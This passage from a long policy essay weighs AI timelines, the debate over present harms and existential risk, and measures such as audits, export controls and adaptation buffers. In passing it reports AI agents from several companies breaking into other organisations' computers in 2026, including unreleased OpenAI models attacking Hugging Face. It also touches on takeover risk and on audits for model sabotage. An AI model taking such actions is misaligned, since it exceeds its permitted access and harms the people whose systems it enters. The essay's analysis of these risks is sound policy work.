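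Other economists interpret the productivity statistics differently. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that AI did not cause the growth of 2024 and 2025, and that growth had since slowed. Imas saw signs of gains from AI in revised national data in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Carollo and colleagues think most of the recent rise began before generative AI spread. Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis found in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that AI raised productivity, but the result depended on which model they used.

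The effect on jobs is no clearer. Carollo and colleagues report some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls it premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups of workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect small effects in 2026. Such effects are evidence against the view that better models would transform the economy almost at once, but they are weak evidence against the forecasts for 2027, because those forecasts have AI taking over research inside a few companies before it changes much outside them.

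### Research that needs no outside customers

An AI company can use its own inventions the day it makes them. It doesn't need customers to do this, its staff are unusually keen to try new tools, and it can reorganise a research team within weeks. All four stages can therefore happen within one company. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before concerns this kind of internal use. An intelligence explosion could begin while adoption elsewhere was still limited, with most doctors, for example, still using AI to transcribe their notes.

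*Lab vs. Life*, a critique of the 2025 essay, questions whether each round of AI progress has to wait for the last one to be widely adopted. It suggests that an AI with superhuman coding ability might also have developed general skills that would let it master other work with little outside feedback. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) disputes the argument based on historical precedent. Effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual, so a slow start does not show that AI will keep following the pattern of electricity.

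Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, because benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, and much of what limits its use lies outside the technology. Clinical trials, for example, would still take time even if an AI could redesign itself.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to taking over AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In a project called CRUX, they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. METR also found that AI does poorly on work that calls for judgement, which supports their view. But METR found the doubled pace at a company that still employs human researchers, so AI may be able to speed up research a great deal without good judgement of its own.

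The reply about deployment is stronger for benefits than for dangers. A new drug helps nobody until doctors prescribe it, but an AI model can do harm before its release, as when models that OpenAI had not yet released attacked Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a model with access to other people's computers is already deployed. Their essay recommends giving each system only the access it needs, which might have prevented the attack. But if such a model counts as deployed, the deployment that matters most happens inside AI companies, where regulators of medicine, aviation or road traffic have little authority.

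The guide separates its economic argument from its safety argument. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models will not remove the barriers to diffusion. They also argue that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, through measures such as monitoring and restricted access. They acknowledge that a reader may accept one argument without the other, so someone could expect a slow economic transition and still share Christiano's fear of a takeover.

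The guide concedes in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues now treat measuring progress towards it as one of their main research questions, and plan to repeat the CRUX tests regularly with newer models. If expert reviewers started to accept the agents' papers, Kapoor and colleagues would lose one of their best reasons for thinking that AI cannot yet do the research alone.

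## The case for putting present harms first, and whether warnings about the future crowd them out

Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, some people have already lost a job, a loan or their freedom because of it. In Scientific American in 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They considered these harms, not the end of humanity, the real threat from AI. Regulators can identify the victims of such harms and the companies responsible, which is not possible for an AI takeover that has not happened.

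Many who want to put present harms first also make the distraction argument, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention, money and law away from people whom AI is hurting now, and that this suits AI companies. The two views are separable, since someone could give priority to preventing wrongful arrests and still doubt that warnings about extinction make this harder.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

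In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. The paper's listed authors objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They argued that the harms result from the acts of people and corporations who deploy automated systems, and they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

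Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them supporting some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, objected on moral grounds in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

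That autumn the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers, signed an open letter of protest. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces its main passages. The signatories objected that the event was closed, that it was about "remote" existential risks, and that the companies building the systems could help shape the rules there. They wrote that millions of people were already being harmed, and gave the examples of being "fired from your job by algorithm" and of lenders profiling borrowers by postcode. They also argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

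Other critics saw less need to choose between present harms and uncertain future hazards. Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to President Biden, shared a statement on Twitter and told followers that a working group of researchers wanted urgent attention for both. According to VentureBeat, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the statement.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the usual list of present harms nor the extinction debate captures what AI may do in the global South. In Kenya, misinformation campaigns had already disrupted politics before today's language models appeared. The paper accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

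### Who gains from the warnings

More recent versions of the argument focus on the companies' interests. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls artificial general intelligence a vague term that helps executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its makers can protect people from it. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru similarly says executives imply that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anybody else does.

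In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for slower development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, complained that executives talk like bystanders to a danger that somebody else should prevent. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, also wanted the companies to answer for the tools they created.

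Gebru's more specific charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In an interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru argues that AI companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Two days before that interview, Amodei, Musk and other executives had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. Gebru's theory predicts voluntary standards, but one would also expect them from an administration that dislikes regulation. The same administration refused the slowdown that the executives had asked for.

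In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the theory outright. Many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed. Researchers with no stake in the companies are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

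This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and did not start as marketing, but weaker evidence about who benefits, since a sincere warning can still help the person who gives it. Lennard makes the same distinction, and calls the talk of existential risk "highly convenient" whatever the executives believe. The claim about motives is also hard to test. Gebru thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic amplified their warnings because they were about to sell shares to the public, and that they are now using the warnings as an excuse not to sell. Because her theory explains both decisions, neither can count as evidence against it. It would be easier to check whether particular rules that the companies support have raised costs for smaller rivals or reduced the companies' own liability.

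### Whether the public can worry about both

The distraction argument concerns public attention, money and law, and researchers have tested the claim about attention most directly. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

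Each participant either saw no headlines or read five, with short lead texts, about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with seeing no headlines. If the existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

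| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | P value, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
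| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05. The existential headlines reliably raised concern about existential risks. If anything, they also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Only the second study's result for impact supports the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the third study's published figures runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the second study's.

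Participants in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. So the headlines would have had to overcome a strong existing tendency to put immediate harms first, which is the priority critics want to protect.

The result has limits that matter for policy. Reading five headlines is very different from living through months of news about extinction. Rating scales also let people give every problem a high score, whereas a newspaper's front page has limited space. Hoes was more cautious than the article's title when speaking to the University of Zurich, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

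Other evidence suggests that warnings about extinction compete poorly for attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. In their tests on 1,063 people, concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. The findings date from November 2025, before the incidents of 2026 gave people concrete events to connect with the larger fears.

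By October 2026, American opinion had turned against the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from that year, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded its question differently, which may explain much of the spread. In polls that reported results by party, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans. We can't tell from the answers which danger people had in mind, since someone afraid of losing a job and someone afraid of an AI takeover would both choose "too fast".

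At a meeting with a member of Congress in suburban New Jersey, Barrett heard neighbours ask about both data centres that use too many resources and "recursively self-improving" machines. The local backlash that Lennard thought the executives wanted to bury did not fade after their warnings. The midterm elections took place less than two months later, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, listed a post-election discussion titled "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy".

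### Grants and laws

Money and legislative time are more limited than people's capacity to worry, so we cannot tell from public opinion whether warnings about catastrophe take them away from present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, warned in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones would divert resources and legislators' attention.

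That year's grants show no such diversion. In August 2023, several months after the pause letter, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's 2021 grant to the league had been $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

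These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a smaller loss, and they end too early to show what happened after safety organisations grew. Public interest in AI grew greatly in 2023, and foundations might have given still more to work on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. But effective altruists who fund work on catastrophic risk might not otherwise have paid for lawsuits over wage theft. A better test would be to compare how much foundations that support both kinds of work spend on each over several years.

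President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most advanced models, and Buolamwini praised its breadth. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) At the Bletchley summit a few days later, however, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers argued that existing international bodies and national laws were better places to deal with present harms. That is a reasonable division of labour if someone does deal with those harms at home. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said at the time that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

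Crowding out is easier to see at a summit than in an opinion poll because a summit has a fixed number of seats. The trade unions that complained about Bletchley wanted to attend, and a company executive took a place that a union official could have had. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between individuals and institutions when it discusses Hoes and Gilardi. Their result is evidence against the claim that warnings about the future distract individuals from present harms, but it leaves open how those warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

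Parliaments can resist this pressure. The House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The balance may be different in Congress, where the three bills that Hashim and colleagues consider serious all deal with dangerous models, though they were looking for strong bills of that kind and their count doesn't cover bills on surveillance or hiring software. Somebody trying to show crowding out would have to find proposals about present harms that lost committee time or sponsors to the newer bills, and rule out ordinary lobbying as the reason.

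### When "remote" no longer answers the worry

The Bletchley signatories could call existential risks remote in 2023 because few people expected systems that dangerous to arrive soon. If an AI that can take over AI research may arrive in 2027, distance in time is no longer a reason to wait. Those who still want to put present harms first have to argue that catastrophe is unlikely, that the evidence for it is poor, or that the proposed remedies serve the wrong people.

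Gebru argues that an AI catastrophe is unlikely or, more strongly, that "magical machine gods don't exist". This objection applies equally to forecasts for 2027 and 2060. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial against talk of an "AI doomsday", explains that doubt is not enough, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Even if Paul Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of a takeover next year were ten times too high, the risk would justify a great deal of preparation. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore needs a reason to think it is tiny.

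Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, questions the evidence instead. In an article that AI Now dates to November 2026, Khlaaf separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and points to established methods of risk assessment. Engineers who assess aircraft or power stations can use records of past failures, whereas Christiano has only judgement and early warning signs. Outsiders also cannot check most of what METR saw at Anthropic. But a record of failures comes too late if the first serious one is irreversible, so Khlaaf's standard suits some risks much better than others.

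Attacks by autonomous software would have sounded speculative in 2023, but they became a present harm in 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded into other organisations' computers. The OpenAI case has a company to hold liable and an identifiable victim, Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she criticised the pause letter. Gebru could attribute the attack to a faulty product, while Christiano could see it as an early sign of systems that people cannot control. Both descriptions fit, and both support holding OpenAI responsible.

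Shorter timelines increase the competition for policymakers' time. When advanced AI seemed decades away, a legislature could pass a law on hiring software first and return to superintelligence later. If both matter before the end of 2027, they compete for time in the same session. But work on present harms often helps people immediately, as when someone is released after a wrongful arrest, and that person benefits whatever happens in 2028.

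The worry about corporate power grows stronger as the forecast date gets closer. Jurkovic's one-year plan relies on persuading the companies and on outside assessors. That may be the best way to influence what happens next year, but it leaves the companies to decide which assessors get access and what the public may read, which is the dependence that the Bletchley signatories feared.

### Harms and risks with the same causes

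Some researchers answer the distraction argument by denying that present harms and future risks are separate problems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can magnify other threats to humanity, even if no machine has goals of its own. For example, if recommendation software and fake videos leave citizens unable to agree on basic facts, a government may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis worse. Reducing that harm would then protect people now and make a later catastrophe less likely.

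Present and future harms overlap most clearly when both come from a powerful company that outsiders cannot inspect. Secrecy protects an employer who dismisses workers by algorithm, and it also hides what an unreleased model does inside a laboratory. Clear liability would give both the employer and the laboratory a reason to be careful. Such shared causes are one basis for joint policy programmes.

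The reply has weak points, however. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research, so it cannot show how much extinction risk a law against biased lending would remove. The law might remove almost none, because auditing lending software does not stop a thief from copying an advanced model. Better security at Anthropic would not help rejected borrowers either. The argument about slow damage to public trust also weakens as timelines shrink, since that damage would have little time to matter if the decisive events come in 2027.

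Sometimes the remedies conflict. A licence that only a few rich companies can obtain might keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would add to the concentration of power that critics of those companies already oppose. Open release of models spreads that power but makes dangerous capabilities harder to contain. Even though the dangers share causes, a government would still have to decide which it considers worse.

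Prioritizing present harms because they may contribute to extinction also poses a moral problem, since harms with no such connection get lower priority. Wage theft through management software probably has no effect on humanity's survival, but the workers are still owed their wages.

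## Which policies hold up on any timeline, and what a wrong bet costs

Governments can put off some of these choices by starting with measures that help no matter which danger worries them most or when advanced AI arrives. In the March 2025 newsletter issue *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark tried to separate such measures from riskier ones. He expected powerful AI during the current presidential term but worried about recommending policies that made sense only if that forecast was right.

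### Clark's two lists

Clark described four actions as "no regret", because they would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

- building up independent organisations that measure and test AI systems
- helping governments monitor how AI changes the economy
- investing in chip factories and electricity generation
- improving security at the leading AI companies

Clark thought these measures would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Governments and companies might then need stronger ones, which they would regret if powerful AI came later. One was security so strict that working at an AI company would be miserable. This would also slow technical progress, and companies might drop it after a few years. Another was a law requiring outsiders to test models before release. Clark expected a backlash like the one in 2024 against SB 1047,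 a California safety bill that the governor vetoed.

Loudly publicising particular misuses of AI, perhaps with demonstrations, might win officials' attention. But if the misuses never happened, the people who warned of them would look alarmist, and the public would take later warnings less seriously. A demonstration might also give someone the idea of attempting the misuse.

"No regret" is too generous a label for the investment in chips and power, because it lets AI companies train and run larger models sooner. If AI came early, anyone who wanted a slowdown in 2027 would regret that. Clark's own company also needs both chips and power. Power stations are the safer investment, since factories and homes can use the electricity if AI demand is lower than expected.

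### What had become of the lists by December 2026

Outside evaluation has advanced furthest. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the six agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep its promise just by signing a contract with one.

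Progress on the rest of the no-regret list is uneven. American statistical agencies now measure AI use and its effect on productivity, but estimates of how many firms use AI still vary widely. Companies have paid for a lot of computing capacity with little persuasion. Security has improved against some threats, but Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. Stopping a state would take security closer to the strict measures on Clark's second list.

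Testing before release is now government policy, but it is voluntary. Under President Trump's June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model whose hacking abilities cross a classified threshold. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes this as a sharp change of position. But Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly rules out any power to license models.

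The backlash Clark predicted came even though the testing was voluntary. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears for American competitiveness. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

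Opinion then moved the other way. In August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House settled the details of the tests, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A month later OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including required evaluations before a model is deployed, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). OpenAI, one of the largest developers, was now requesting roughly what Clark had expected to provoke a backlash. It may also have wanted a single national rule because that could be easier to follow than many state laws.

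The vice president made clear that the administration still prefers cooperation to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The practical difference between the two may be smaller than it sounds. Hashim and colleagues think a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

Clark foresaw the first reaction to pre-release testing but not how quickly incidents would change it. The political opposition to a measure depends on when somebody proposes it, so a list of regrettable actions can go out of date within 18 months. Similarly, people who loudly warned that AI agents would attack other organisations' computers have not looked foolish so far, because such attacks did happen.

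### Backing the same measure for different reasons

Clark sorted measures by date. An older paper, Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021), instead proposes looking for measures that people can support while disagreeing about dates and much else. It borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", which is an agreement on what to do that leaves the reasons unsettled. Countries with very different philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute has no solution in sight and a shared practical problem is urgent.

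Stix and Maas proposed four areas where people focused on short-term and long-term risks could cooperate: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, defences against disinformation, and limits on systems that manipulate citizens. For example, people who worry about companies exploiting personal data now could support the same privacy law as people who fear that a future regime could use the same tools to entrench its values permanently.

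Stix and Maas have some reason from history to think that unity helps. Scientists who agreed on concrete goals persuaded American officials to limit missile defences, which helped make a 1972 treaty possible. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to shape policy. A few cases can't prove that unity helps, since the scientists may have agreed because their problem was simpler.

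Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) looks for common ground for the near-term and long-term AI camps in the period between the two. Baum defines near-term AI as systems that exist or have a clear path to completion, and long-term AI as systems with at least human-level general intelligence. Baum hypothesizes that some part of the medium term matters to both camps, because it still raises today's problems and already shapes the most advanced systems. It might also be a "dead zone", too uncertain for people who study present harms and too unimportant for those who study superintelligence.

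A long medium term makes a dead zone more likely, because today's technology and institutions would have more time to change. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, the medium term lasts about a year and almost everything in it concerns both camps. But short timelines weaken Baum's main practical suggestion, building governance institutions that last. Baum's models are the United Nations Security Council, whose permanent members still reflect the outcome of the Second World War, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. Nobody could build an equivalent in a year, so governments would have to rely on existing institutions.

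Audits of AI companies seem well suited to an incompletely theorized agreement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that people who consider AI normal and people who consider it abnormal both support audits, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers. Shortly before the June order, they still saw no concrete federal action on any of these.

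A 269-page bill from June 2026 would have required audits of four leading developers twice a year in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development. It failed because of the freeze. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a revolt that included labour unions and consumer advocates, and House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the bill did too little about advanced AI.

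How much that freeze matters to people depends partly on their planning horizon. Someone who expects the decisive events in 2027 loses little if a state cannot pass a law in 2028, while a worker unfairly dismissed by software may have only state law for protection. But Jurkovic's one-year plan includes lobbying California, so the freeze would also have hurt some people with short timelines. A Senate draft in September would again have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues consider serious would override stronger state laws.

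Stix and Maas expected other failures too. An agreement may collapse when AI changes, because nobody worked out its limits. It may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or the parties may agree only on a vague principle, which is a risk with the December promise to hire auditors. An auditor who looks for discrimination needs different skills and access from one who looks for signs that a model would sabotage its developer, so the two camps could both welcome "audits" while expecting different work.

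### Export controls over three years and over thirteen

The value of American limits on chip sales to China may reverse with time. For the first few years, China can buy fewer of the chips that companies need to train the most advanced models. But the limits also push Chinese firms to develop their own chips, and Ord notes in the Forethought essay that by 2035 they would have had 13 years to do so and might be ahead. Ord adds that the White House considered this while drafting the limits but was focused on shorter timelines.

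A simple calculation shows how much depends on the forecast. Suppose the controls help the United States if transformative AI arrives before 2035 and hurt it if AI arrives later. They are worth having, on average, if:

chance of AI before 2035 × benefit > chance of AI from 2035 on × cost

Ord gives a 20% chance within five years and 50% by 2038, which puts the chance before 2035 at very roughly 37%. At that probability, the controls would be worthwhile only if the early benefit were at least about 1.7 times the later harm. Kokotajlo's forecast from before November implies a chance of about 70%, so the controls would be worthwhile even if the later harm were twice the early benefit. The 2035 crossover is only an illustration, and someone who cares more about cooperation with China than about an American lead would define benefit and harm differently.

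Helen Toner told Wiblin that there had been very little clarity or agreement about the goal of the controls, partly because hurting China was one of the few aims that American politicians shared. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two possible goals. One is to prevent anyone from running a dangerous model on eight chips in a basement, which controls cannot do. The more realistic goal is to limit how many players can build the largest computing clusters, which may hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

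Poor enforcement makes export controls a worse bargain in both periods. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Each smuggled chip reduces the early benefit of the controls, while China still has a reason to develop its own chips.

The arguments against the controls may also become truer with time. Companies argue that if America refuses deals like the reported sale of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, China will make the same offer. Toner told 80,000 Hours that this argument was totally disconnected from what China can do. By 2035 it might be accurate, partly because of the controls. Lifting them now would probably not restore the situation of 2022, because Chinese firms have learned that America can cut off their supply.

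### Keeping a capability from spreading, or using the delay

Some people want to keep dangerous AI models out of terrorists' hands indefinitely. Toner thinks this would fail because the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank that fast, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

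The delay is still useful. Toner calls the period between a dangerous capability first appearing and its becoming widely available an adaptation buffer. People can use that time to prepare, because they know what criminals will soon be able to do. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued for reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

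Toner suggests preparing for hacking by training the operators of power grids and similar systems, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Toner's suggestions for engineered diseases include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as a sketch rather than expert recommendations. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities let preparation begin earlier.

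Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion but expect restrictions to gain less time, delaying the spread of a capability by a few months at most. They also doubt that the American government is good at the necessary work, which requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. That helps explain why officials turn to restrictions, which the president can impose alone. If governments rely on restrictions and neglect defences, one cheaper training method could expose everybody at once.

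Faster progress can shorten or lengthen the buffer, depending on who speeds up. Suppose that at the old pace the leading company would develop a dangerous capability in 12 months and freely available models would match it six months later, leaving a six-month buffer.

| Who doubles their pace | Leading company has it | Widely available | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
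| Everybody | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Only the leading company | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |

The actual situation may lie between the last two rows, since METR's published data show that progress sped up more at Anthropic than among developers as a whole. Anthropic's rivals could still catch up by studying its public models or stealing its unreleased ones.

The extra time in the last row comes at the start, when the model may exist only inside the company, so defenders can't use that time unless the company tells them about the model. The June order partly addresses this problem. After the government has seen a model, selected "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, get early access to strengthen their defences. Cutting the government's window from 90 days to 30 left it less time to test and plan, although partners may get the model sooner.

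The scheme's secrecy limits its value as a buffer. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not published its testing framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan count among the organisations with the weakest defences, therefore cannot tell whether they qualify.

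If everybody doubles their pace, twice as many dangerous capabilities appear each year and defenders have half as long to deal with each one. Extra staff can train more power companies at once but cannot halve the length of a vaccine trial. This favours defences that work against many threats and that governments can start building before they know which threat will come first. Toner admits that adaptation might fail if several new dangers arrived within a few years, along with economic turmoil and a risk of losing control of AI. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. A year's warning of an AI takeover would be of little use if nobody knew what defence to build.

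### Acting too early and acting too late

Defences such as disease monitoring are easy to justify because they help even without AI. Restrictions on AI companies raise what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". In the first edition, published in January 2025, nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained that measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective. But if governments wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and some harms may become impossible to prevent. The dilemma is worst when capabilities advance in sudden leaps.

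Kapoor and Narayanan put more of the burden of proof on those who want to act early. They think a restriction needs a stronger justification if it rests on predicted harm, falls on people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Officials and courts later undid those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. That error was harmful but reversible. An AI takeover would probably be irreversible, so the comparison is weakest for the danger that worries Christiano.

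The report's experts described two partial solutions. Governments can decide in advance which findings would trigger which measures, or require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A trigger imposes little burden if advanced AI arrives late, because nothing happens until the evidence appears. But it works only if somebody is collecting that evidence, so outside evaluation is more valuable than it looks on Clark's list.

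Warnings can also come too early. Ord advised against naming a single year partly because of the risk to reputation. Ord expects some people to declare the forecasters discredited during 2027, because so many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. If transformative AI has still not arrived by 2035, people who work on its risks may have lost much of their influence just when governments need their advice.

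Research on disasters gives a rough idea of how much harm false alarms might do. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Roughly three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies by area. Where it was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. However, *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), a study of two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996, found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether residents evacuated.

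The phrasing of a warning also seems to matter. In Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants in an experiment decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They followed advice less when it produced more false alarms, but a modest cut in false alarms made little difference. Telling them the probability of frost improved their compliance and their decisions. This supports Ord's preference for giving a range of odds instead of a date.

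Suppose one failed warning makes the next a fifth less effective, that a successful warning does equal good now or later, and that AI is sure to arrive eventually. Warning now is then worthwhile if the chance of AI arriving soon is above about 1 in 6:

p > 0.2 × (1 − p), so p > 0.17

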